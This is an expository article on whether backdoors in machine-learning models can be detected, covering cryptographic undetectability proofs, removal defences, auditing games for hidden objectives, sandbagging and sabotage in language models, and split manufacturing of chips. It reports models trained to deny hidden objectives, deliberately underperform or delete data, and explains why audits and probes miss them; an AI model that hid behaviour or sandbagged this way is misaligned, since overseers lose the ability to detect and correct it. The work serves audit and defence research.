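A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter *n*, which is comparable to the length of an encryption key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. An advantage is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. For example, 2<sup>−*n*</sup> is negligible, and at *n* = 128 it is about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>. An efficient detector facing such backdoors would have a ROC-AUC, the measure TrojAI uses, of almost exactly 0.5.

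The definition has two main versions. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also has the weights and the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, a white-box tester can run every black-box check and many more.

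| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier feature networks with one hidden layer | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Weights and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard |

### When the tester can only ask questions

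A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. SHA-256 is a candidate, since anyone can hash a file but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash. If such functions exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different outputs. The earlier calculations for 64-bit triggers covered only random guessing, but this theorem applies to any search that runs in a reasonable time.

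Collecting many applications doctored to trigger the backdoor would not help the bank produce a new one either. If the bank had the weights, it might notice that the model contains something extra, but it still couldn't activate the backdoor without the key.

Fine-tuning may not remove this type of backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably notice that nothing had changed. But most natural versions of the backdoor survive gradient descent even without this conversion.

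### When the tester can read the weights

The white-box theorems cover a much narrower class of models, random-feature networks, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker can use honest data and the honest training algorithm, and tamper only with the random numbers.

The proofs are reductions, so anyone with an efficient detector could use it to solve a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible. For the first type of network, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One version asks whether the shortest distance between two points of a lattice is below some length *l* or at least *α* times *l*. This is easy in two dimensions, but the known methods take far too long in high dimensions. A detector would solve the problem for every lattice, including the hardest, so the theorem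 holds even if the problem is easy for many lattices.

For the second type, the problem is sparse PCA, which means finding a hidden pattern that affects only a few of many measurements. Its hardness follows from the hardness of planted clique, the problem of finding a group of people who all know one another in a large network of otherwise random acquaintances.

The lattice-based backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no exclusive power, a weakness that the definition doesn't capture. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's.

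### Do the assumptions still hold?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography with new results that tested these assumptions. An internal version of its model Claude found the results. One paper describes a quantum algorithm for module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure and underlie several US encryption standards. The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but far more slowly than 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

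The 2022 theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. The assumption still stands. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that even the structured standards are safe for now, because the new attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. CIRG expects the attack to improve. If somebody extended it to all lattices and made it efficient, the proof's assumption would fail, though buyers would not automatically gain a detector.

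On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these did not affect the new post-quantum standards. The weaknesses don't refute the black-box theorem, which requires only that some one-way function exists and can still hold if any particular cipher is broken. Neither announcement concerned sparse PCA, and researchers continue to build on its hardness. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), for example, uses it for image classifiers with many layers.

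### What this means for language models

The theorems rule out an efficient detector that works against every backdoor, but not one that works against some. The Microsoft scanner could therefore find 41 of 47 without contradicting them.

The black-box theorem is more relevant to users of hosted models. Formally it concerns classifiers, but it doesn't depend on a model's size or how its developer trained it. An auditor who can only send prompts therefore has little hope of ruling out a well-made backdoor.

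The white-box theorems do not cover today's language models, which have many layers of trained weights. Kalavasis and colleagues later extended white-box undetectability to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. The technique remains far from practical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the models without backdoors in that proof must contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary language models don't. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another construction for language models, in which no efficient tester can find a working trigger even with access to the weights, but the construction does not fully hide that the model has a backdoor.

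Most published backdoors in language models come from poisoned training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that many of these cannot have the same protection. The proof covers backdoors in which the secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the examples' labels. If a model can learn the rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded with an easy secret rule and failed with a cryptographically hard one.

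However, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not activate the backdoor, which the buyer of an unfamiliar model usually doesn't have. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues went further than the 2022 theorems in one direction, with a backdoor for deep networks that even a tester with unlimited computing power can hardly detect. The attacker's key makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. If the first layer reduces *n* input numbers to *m*, the best possible test has an advantage of roughly

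√(*m*/*n*)

apart from slowly growing factors. With a million inputs and *m* = 100, that is about 0.01. Searching for the hidden pairs would not expose the attacker, because honest networks of this type contain such pairs too, and only the key makes them feasible to find.

The proof requires the first layer to be random and fixed, the later layers not to stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range. Language models don't normally meet the first condition, because their developers train the first layer too.

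### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A buyer may not need to detect a backdoor in order to disable it. The 2022 paper itself proposes smoothing, in which the user adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's outputs. For outputs between −1 and 1, the smoothed model *g* satisfies

|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)| ≤ (3.84/*σ*) · (distance between *x* and *y*)

where *σ* is the amount of noise. If *σ* is 10, changing an input by a distance of 1 moves the output by at most 0.384, whatever the attacker did to the model. The cost is accuracy. The average error can rise by up to 2*Lσ*√*d*, where *d* is the number of input values and *L* is how steeply the correct answer can change. With *d* = 100 and *L* = 0.001, the limit is 0.2. An attacker who knows *σ* can also plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

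In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks for the sum of the two results.

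For 20 + 30 modulo 100 with *u* = 57, the program gives 77 for the first question and 73 for the second, because 30 − 57 is −27, or 73 modulo 100. The third question adds 77 and 73 to get 150, or 50 modulo 100. Since the program answers each question wrongly at most 15% of the time, all three answers are right at least 55% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which soon becomes very reliable.

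The 2024 team proved that similar methods work on models when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes short decision trees. The methods require only query access and no assumptions about how the attacker built the model. But the task must have a simple structure, and nobody has shown that answering questions in ordinary language has one. The team calls its results preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually protect real models.

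### When a defender can catch the trigger in use

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who examines each input as it arrives. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* from a known class, and a source of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class that gives a different answer for the trigger, but differs from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
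4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to *ε* times the VC dimension of the class, until it reaches the 50% of guessing. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. It is 1 for rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold", because no such rule can give yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one. If the VC dimension is 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in ten million is easy to catch, while one that affects one in a thousand may not be.

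Rare backdoors are easier to catch here, although they are the hardest to find with random tests. The defender trains several new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers. These samples seldom include an input whose answer the backdoor changed, so most of the new functions give the original answer to the trigger. If a majority disagree with the suspect function about the input it has just received, the defender rejects that input.

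If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class, an efficient defender can also protect that class. Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and an attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs needs a long series to single them out. In a tree with 1,000 possible end points, a uniformly random input has at most about a one in a million chance of needing 30 or more tests. The defender can therefore reject inputs that need too many.

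But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Language models are also too complicated for the defences that Christiano and colleagues proved to work. And the game requires the attacker's method to succeed for a randomly chosen trigger, but a real attacker can choose a trigger that suits the model.

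### Hiding in silicon and hiding in numbers

A hardware Trojan has to exist physically, as transistors, wires or differences in how the foundry treated the silicon, so enough magnification can in principle reveal it, even if the cost is prohibitive. The look-alike cells that inspection missed at 28 nanometres still had physical differences that more specialised microscopy could show.

Magnification has no counterpart for a model, because the tester can already read every weight exactly. But the tester has no feasible way to calculate how the model will behave on every possible input. Faster computers help only a little. If finding a trigger takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for an *n*-bit key, an attacker can cancel out a millionfold increase in speed by adding 20 bits to the key.

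Chip inspectors avoid this calculation by checking each cell against the layout, without working out what the whole circuit does. If the designer had put the Trojan in the layout, the inspectors would have to understand the circuit. They would then face the same difficulty in principle, because the negative result of Christiano and colleagues is about circuits of logic gates, which is what a digital chip contains. In practice, obfuscation is currently far too inefficient for a real chip.

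A trusted copy makes checking a model just as simple. Comparing hashes exposes any changed weight, even if nobody could work out what the change does. The buyer in the 2022 theorems has no such copy because the supplier trained the model. The buyer could obtain one by choosing the random numbers for training and having the supplier prove that it used them and followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs take considerably more computation than the training itself. They also work only when the buyer already knows how to train the model and needs the supplier just for computing power.

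## Blind audits of language models with planted behaviour

Researchers use auditing games to measure how often a skilled auditor would find a hidden behaviour in a real language model, which the theorems do not show. One team trains a model to behave in some unwanted way, and another team investigates it without knowing what the behaviour is. The behaviour may be a backdoor, but it may also have no fixed trigger and appear in many ordinary conversations.

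### The four-team audit of 2025

Most later games build on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models instead of doing what users wanted. The model first learned 52 invented beliefs about what reward models prefer. It then learned to act on them, and finally to deny its objective when questioned.

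Four teams investigated for a few days. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the weights and samples of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send queries, and failed despite extensive efforts. The researchers used three main techniques:

- Reading internal features: a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features, showed which features became active when the model pursued its objective.
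- Searching the training data: semantic search finds documents by meaning, so an auditor who notices an odd habit can look for texts that might explain it.
- Interviewing the model: the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant.

An auditor who interviews a model may need many samples before one reveals a planted belief. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites the original success rates. The model revealed something about its planted beliefs in 1.2% of samples when it wrote as the user, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about the assistant in the third person. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples of the first type, or 25 of the second, for a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer.

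Neither technique worked on the replica that Sheshadri and colleagues built from Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Its concealment training also protected it against these unusual ways of asking. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature that was active when the replica acted on its planted beliefs, but in the original Llama the same feature responded to chemistry terms and other technical text. The researchers do not know whether finding the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

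### What training data are worth to an auditor

The three successful teams of 2025 had both weights and data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. Human auditors also can't repeat a game once they know the answer, but Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat it. One agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. It often stuck with an early idea, but running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Semantic search and tools for reading the model's internals were key to solving the game. The developers had used this game to improve the agent, so success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

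In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured the value of training data more directly. They also measured how often an audit wrongly flags a harmless model, which the 2025 game couldn't do because its only model had a planted behaviour. Their agent checks models that customers have fine-tuned through a provider's service and gives each a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight malicious fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools.

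| What the agent could use | Malicious models detected at 1% false positives | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model and its base | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Queries and training data | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Queries, training data and an adaptable test of harmful requests | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Queries alone were almost useless because the malicious models behaved well unless someone asked in the right way. The agent learned how to ask by reading the training data. In one audit, it read three training examples written in a secret code, worked out the code and used it to ask the base model and the fine-tuned model a harmful question. The base model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one answered. Reading examples helped less when only 1% of the training examples were harmful.

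The detection rates are less precise than they look, because a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. If the threshold allows no false alarms, detection with all tools drops from 56.2% to 6.2%, while the configuration in the fourth row still detects 45.3%.

A provider has the training data because its customer uploaded them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has only the weights.

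### Accusing clean models

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game in which false accusations counted against the auditors (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared three clean models and two that sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately underperformed on tests, which could hide a dangerous ability. The team also gave some of the models harmless oddities to mislead the three or four auditors.

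In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could question the models, study their answers and examine their activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability they gave that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
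| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors judged one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two, whereas tossing a coin would have got two or three right. They accused all three clean models of sandbagging in phase one and two of them in phase two. After phase one, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probabilities they reported may be exaggerated, because to win they had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every clean one.

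The auditors' most striking mistake was with Yew. They took its ordinary failures for sandbagging because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. Yew gave the same answers as a model they had as a trusted reference, but the rules forbade them to work out which original model each suspect came from.

Looking for suspicious answers and trying different prompts mostly misled the auditors. Probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations, gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But double negatives also produced high scores, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

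Training worked best. The auditors fine-tuned a model on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score on the whole test jumped. This exposed Cedar. Later analysis found that it would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the auditors had run out of time. Clean models sometimes improved too, including Baobab by 10 points on a difficult science test, so a jump does not prove sandbagging. As with some of the backdoor defences, removing the behaviour was easier than detecting it. The same training restored full performance in both sandbagging models, and Taylor and colleagues recommend it to developers for that purpose.

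In an earlier trial with simpler models, the auditors accused none of the three clean ones, which had no misleading oddities. The number of false accusations in a game therefore depends partly on how strange its clean models are. Commercial models have odd habits of their own, so a buyer can't assume they will be as easy to clear as the clean models in the earlier trial.

Auditors did much better in an Anthropic game from January 2026. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. A human auditor and an automated agent had two hours to tell them from two benign models. They classified all five correctly, assigning a probability of sabotage above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each benign model.

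The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, but these did not stand out among thousands of others when it summarised its findings. The human found these conversations by reading the ones with the most worrying scores.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Individual games involve few models, so it is hard to tell which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing this, all based on Llama 3.3. The models cover 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, with four versions of each. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other to conceal the behaviour.

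An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of as a chat.

Most of that gain came from models trained on documents, where the success rate was above 80%. The average success rate was only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, and on these no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

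Tools for examining a model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. One of these internal tools alters a model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. The auditing agent investigated these false reports, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, or did not use a helpful tool.

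These results do not contradict the earlier success with internal features, because the AuditBench agent had no training data to search. They also do not measure false accusations, because every model had a planted behaviour and the scoring did not penalise nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

A capable adversary would choose a behaviour that auditors are likely to miss, so success against planted ones may give false confidence. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be unusually easy to audit. Minder and colleagues found that training for one narrow purpose can leave readable traces in the activations. A behaviour that emerged more gradually might not leave such traces. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore test tools on models trained in several ways, since nobody knows which way best resembles future models. Anthropic's developers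 also concede that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, but point out that they couldn't measure what an auditor misses without a known answer.

Artificial training can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 small models with planted quirks. An auditing tool that translates a model's activations into words revealed the quirks more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76, apparently because damage from the training had obscured the evidence. In some models trained on documents, the activations instead revealed the planted subject too readily. A tool's score can therefore be too low or too high, depending on how the test model was trained.

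Another response is to test methods on behaviours that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied a version of Qwen3.6 that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. Their test prompts showed no sign of this, although other researchers had found prompts that caused it in a large search. Kane and colleagues trained the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, but let only a small, random share *p* of the trainable weights change. They then calculated

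*R* = (score after training the share *p*) / (score after training all of them)

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A model that already has the tendency should need little training to show it openly, so its *R* should be high. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the earlier search had been able to provoke.

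This is useful evidence that an auditing method can work outside artificial cases. However, the auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. An accidental habit also differs from a behaviour that someone designed to escape detection.

The sandbagging game came closest to simulating a capable adversary, because the team that made the models also chose the tests and tried to provoke false alarms. The auditors did far worse there than in the other games between people. But the rules barred that team from training its models to defeat tools that read activations, which a real adversary could do. Taylor and colleagues say their models may have been harder to detect than models that learn to sandbag by accident, whose written reasoning might reveal plans to sandbag. However, training may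 restore full performance more easily in models with planted sandbagging.

### Blind tests on chips and on models

As in these games, one researcher in the four-chip study made the changes and the others looked for them. On one chip, the software found every randomly placed change but missed almost all swaps between look-alike cells, which confirmed the objection about unrepresentative test cases. In the 7-nanometre contest, the attackers also became more successful once they had time to improve their methods. For both reasons, results from a single round of an auditing game deserve caution.

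False alarms are much easier to measure on chips. The four chips had over three million unaltered cells, and TrojAI's secret test sets often included dozens or more clean models, but the game with the saboteurs had only two clean models. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still clear both of them one time in four.

None of these exercises measures how common the threat is, because the researchers chose how many chips or models to alter. A buyer needs to know this to interpret an alarm, as with the flagged cells on the four chips. If one in a thousand models were malicious, only about 5% of the alarms from Egler and colleagues' agent would be correct, even at its best detection rate with 1% false positives.

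## Dividing a chip between two factories: split manufacturing

Split manufacturing tries to prevent a foundry from inserting a hidden function, while audits and inspections look for one after someone has had the chance to insert it. The designer divides the work between two foundries to keep part of the design from the one they don't trust. That foundry, which is advanced, makes the transistors and the lowest wiring. A trusted foundry, which can be less advanced, then adds the rest of the wiring on top.

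Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford suggested the technique to DARPA, the US military's research agency, in about 2006, according to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020). IARPA took it up in 2011 with its Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC) programme. By then, a few large commercial foundries, many of them abroad, dominated the production of advanced chips. *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (Polla, 2011), a presentation to prospective participants, set the goal of using such foundries with "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuitry.

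### Why half a design should hinder an attacker

The upper layers of wiring are coarser, so they suit an older factory. *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) describes a 45-nanometre process in which the wire spacing grows from 130 nanometres in the lowest layer to 1,600 nanometres in the highest.

The untrusted foundry can still recognise each standard cell and follow the short wires between neighbouring cells, but many wires end at the top of its half. To build a Trojan that gives any program full control of a processor, an attacker there has to find the few gates that handle access rights. These may look the same as thousands of others until the upper wiring connects them. In the 7-nanometre contest described earlier, by contrast, the attackers had the complete layout and knew which parts held sensitive data.

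Polla expected a further benefit. The trusted factory adds the later wiring, so a malicious circuit might never receive power.

A foundry that only wants the chips to wear out early doesn't need to know the design, because it can weaken them anywhere. Vaidyanathan, Das and Pileggi (2014), in *Detecting reliability attacks during split fabrication using test-only BEOL stack*, describe this kind of sabotage as harder to detect than malicious changes to the circuit. Split manufacturing also doesn't protect against a Trojan already in the design.

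### Joining the two halves

The trusted foundry has to place its first vertical connections, or vias, exactly on the wires that the other foundry left exposed. Perez and Pagliarini give a basic rule for whether two processes fit together:

*W* ≥ *V* + 2*E*

*W* is the minimum width of the exposed wires, *V* is the width of the via, and *E* is the margin of metal that the trusted foundry needs on each side of the via. If the via is 70 nanometres wide and the margin is 15 nanometres, the wires must be at least 100 nanometres wide. Recent processes have more complicated rules for the shapes of vias and the ends of wires.

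The designer also has to choose where to split. A low split hides more connections, but the trusted foundry then has to make finer wires. Polla acknowledged that the first layers of wiring need about as advanced a factory as the transistors do, which partly defeats the purpose of using an older one. A low split can also cut through ready-made blocks, since standard cells typically use two layers of wiring and memories four or five. The designer may then have to redesign these blocks, but the companies that license them don't always supply the full layout.

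### What researchers built

IARPA originally planned to start with 130-nanometre chips and reach 22 nanometres after five years, according to a federal notice reposted by SAM Daily (2011). In March 2016 the programme's manager, Carl McCants, reported that it had moved from 130 to 65 and then to 28 nanometres, according to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016). The next phase was to combine 28-nanometre transistors with 45-nanometre wiring.

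Published measurements come mainly from older generations of chip technology. *Building trusted ICs using split fabrication* (2014), from the Carnegie Mellon group, reports that 130-nanometre test chips split just above the first layer of wiring were negligibly slower and larger than chips made by ordinary production.

The same group made a small memory for image processing, with GlobalFoundries in Singapore as the untrusted foundry and IBM in Burlington, Vermont, as the trusted one. It ran at the same speed as a conventionally made version, took up 75% of the area and used 88% of the power. These savings came from a new design method used only for the split version, so they don't measure the effect of splitting. A second test chip, which converted digital signals to analog ones, is better evidence of that effect. Its split and conventional versions differed by no more than the measurement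 noise.

Another group made a configurable chip at 65 nanometres. Across the published demonstrations, Perez and Pagliarini report almost no manufacturing faults and a speed loss of about 5%. Splitting a chip is therefore technically possible, at least on a small scale. Nobody has mass-produced such chips, so there are no figures for how many would fail in normal production.

### How much the visible half reveals

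If *N* hidden wires each connect one output to one input, there are *N*! ways to pair the outputs with the inputs. For 20 wires, that is about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, far too many to try one by one.

Rajendran and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker can use the positions of the visible parts to help guess the hidden wiring. Design software places connected parts close together because short wires save space and time. In a set of small test circuits, the researchers correctly inferred 96% of the hidden connections on average.

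Later studies found that much less could be inferred in larger circuits. These are the best results in Perez and Pagliarini's comparison of attacks, measured as the share of connections recovered exactly. The attackers worked only from the layout or, in the largest circuit, also knew the design:

| Gates in the circuit | Hidden connections inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| 6 | 100% |
| 3,513 | 94% |
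| 94,249 | 17% |
| 847,000 | 5.5% |

Circuit size explains only part of the differences. For the same circuit of 3,513 gates, one method recovered 94% of the connections in one study and 42% in another, which laid out the circuit as a single block instead of in separate parts. In a third study, which split this circuit above the lowest layer of wiring, an attack recovered only 13%. The test circuits also don't represent real targets well. Many come from a 1985 collection that is meant for testing manufacturing faults and contains no encryption circuits.

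A low percentage matters more for some attackers than for others. Someone who wants to copy the chip needs nearly all the connections, whereas a Trojan may need only a few. If an attacker needs *n* particular hidden wires and infers each correctly with probability *r*, the chance of getting them all right is

*r*<sup>*n*</sup>

provided that the guesses are independent. For five wires, this is 73% when *r* is 0.94, about 1 in 7,000 when it is 0.17, and about 1 in 2 million when it is 0.055. These odds are probably too favourable to the defender, because the guesses are not really independent. Chips often contain many copies of the same block, so an attacker who works out one copy may be able to work out the others. In the largest circuit, researchers could also narrow the choice to a shortlist that included the right connection 82% of the time. Perez and Pagliarini found no agreement on how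 useful such partial knowledge is.

Splitting offers far less protection once the attacker has a working chip to compare with. Researchers in that position reconstructed a logically correct version of every circuit they tested, including the one with 94,249 gates. Chips for military or space use are seldom for sale, and no finished chip exists while the foundry is making the first batch. But a foundry that makes later batches of a commercial product could buy one.

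### Hiding more of the wiring

*Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) formally defines security instead of relying on the attacker to guess badly. It assumes that the attacker has the complete list of gates and connections, and only needs to find out which gate in the visible layout corresponds to which gate on the list. A design is *k*-secure if every gate is indistinguishable from at least *k* − 1 others.

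Suppose a foundry sees three identical NOT gates and five identical AND gates, with no wires between them. Each NOT gate could be any of the three NOT gates on the list, so *k* is 3. An attacker who wants to alter one particular NOT gate has a one in three chance of picking the right one. The attacker could instead alter all three, but that would make the change easier to notice.

The protection requires much more wire and chip area. In a small test circuit, moving all the wires to the hidden half raised *k* from 1 to 48 but required almost six times as much wire. Li and colleagues later reduced this overhead by adding dummy cells and wires to confuse the attacker, but their version of a small circuit still needed 18% more area and 180% more wire for a *k* of 15, and about 58% more area and 295% more wire for a *k* of 25.

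Perez and Pagliarini object to the assumption behind the definition. They argue that anyone who stole the list of connections from the design house could equally have stolen the whole layout, which would make splitting the chip pointless. The objection is fair for secret designs, but chips often include licensed blocks that a foundry may recognise, and some processor designs are public. For these, it is prudent to assume that the attacker knows the design.

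Other researchers moved only selected wires to the trusted side. In one study, this reduced the share of correctly inferred connections in the 3,513-gate circuit from 97.8% to zero, but increased area by 16.7% and power by 9.3%. Measures with less overhead were less effective. Rearranging the connection points between blocks lowered the share in the same circuit only from 94% to 91%, and two attempts to hide connections in the 94,249-gate circuit by moving gates slightly helped the attacker. Most of these results show resistance to a particular attack, and a better attack might recover more connections.

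### Locking the design with a key

Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues (2019), in *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing*, tried to avoid the dependence on particular attacks by adding a secret key. The designer inserts extra gates that make the circuit work correctly only if each receives the right constant value, 0 or 1. The sources of these constants are in the visible half, but the wires that connect them to the gates are entirely in the hidden half. The designer also places the sources at random, so their positions don't reveal which gate each one connects to.

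With 128 such gates, the chance of guessing the whole key is

(1/2)<sup>128</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>

In tests on circuits with tens of thousands of gates, an attack got 51% to 54% of the key bits right on average, about the same as random guessing. The researchers then gave the attacker all the ordinary hidden connections and tried a million random keys, but every resulting circuit still made errors.

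The finished layouts used 15% to 20% more power and were about 6% slower. They were also 9% to 10% smaller than the originals, because the software removed some of the original logic and used the key to restore its function. The overhead could be much higher on very small circuits, with 70% more power used in one case.

The security proof assumes an attacker who wants to recover the complete design. Inserting a Trojan may require only part of it, and the same attack inferred 15% of the ordinary hidden connections when the chip was split at a low layer and 32% at a higher one. The key makes the chip hard to copy, but the experiment doesn't show how well it protects an individual wire that an attacker wants to tamper with. Imeson and colleagues addressed that problem directly, but with much higher overhead.

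### Why few companies use it

In 2017 a working group of the National Defense Industrial Association, a US trade association, examined ways to use commercial foundries for sensitive military chips. Its report, *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication*, concluded that split manufacturing would not be a practical alternative to trusted foundries in the near future.

The group's main reason was that each pair of foundries effectively creates a new manufacturing process. Somebody has to align the layers, check that the materials are compatible, and test the process for reliability. Customers also expect ready-made blocks that already work in that process. The group cited an estimate that the industry spends about $500 million a year developing such blocks for one company, TSMC. The two foundries would also have to share some of their most sensitive technical information.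 Perez and Pagliarini likewise note that foundries compete to have the best process and rarely cooperate.

A foundry's ownership can also change. IBM announced in 2014 that it would sell its chip business to GlobalFoundries. The untrusted and trusted foundries in the 130-nanometre memory experiment therefore ended up with the same parent company, although a separate US subsidiary took over the sensitive work.

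The working group preferred two other approaches. The first is to take sample chips apart and compare them with the design, which it expected to cost $100,000 to $500,000 each time. The second is to divide the design into several complete chips, have different foundries make them, and assemble them at a trusted site. This avoids combining two foundries' processes on one wafer, but it exposes the connections between the chips, and a chip from an untrusted foundry can still contain a Trojan. Sengupta and colleagues similarly suggested that a trusted packaging firm could set their key in the package's wiring, which would remove the need for a second foundry.

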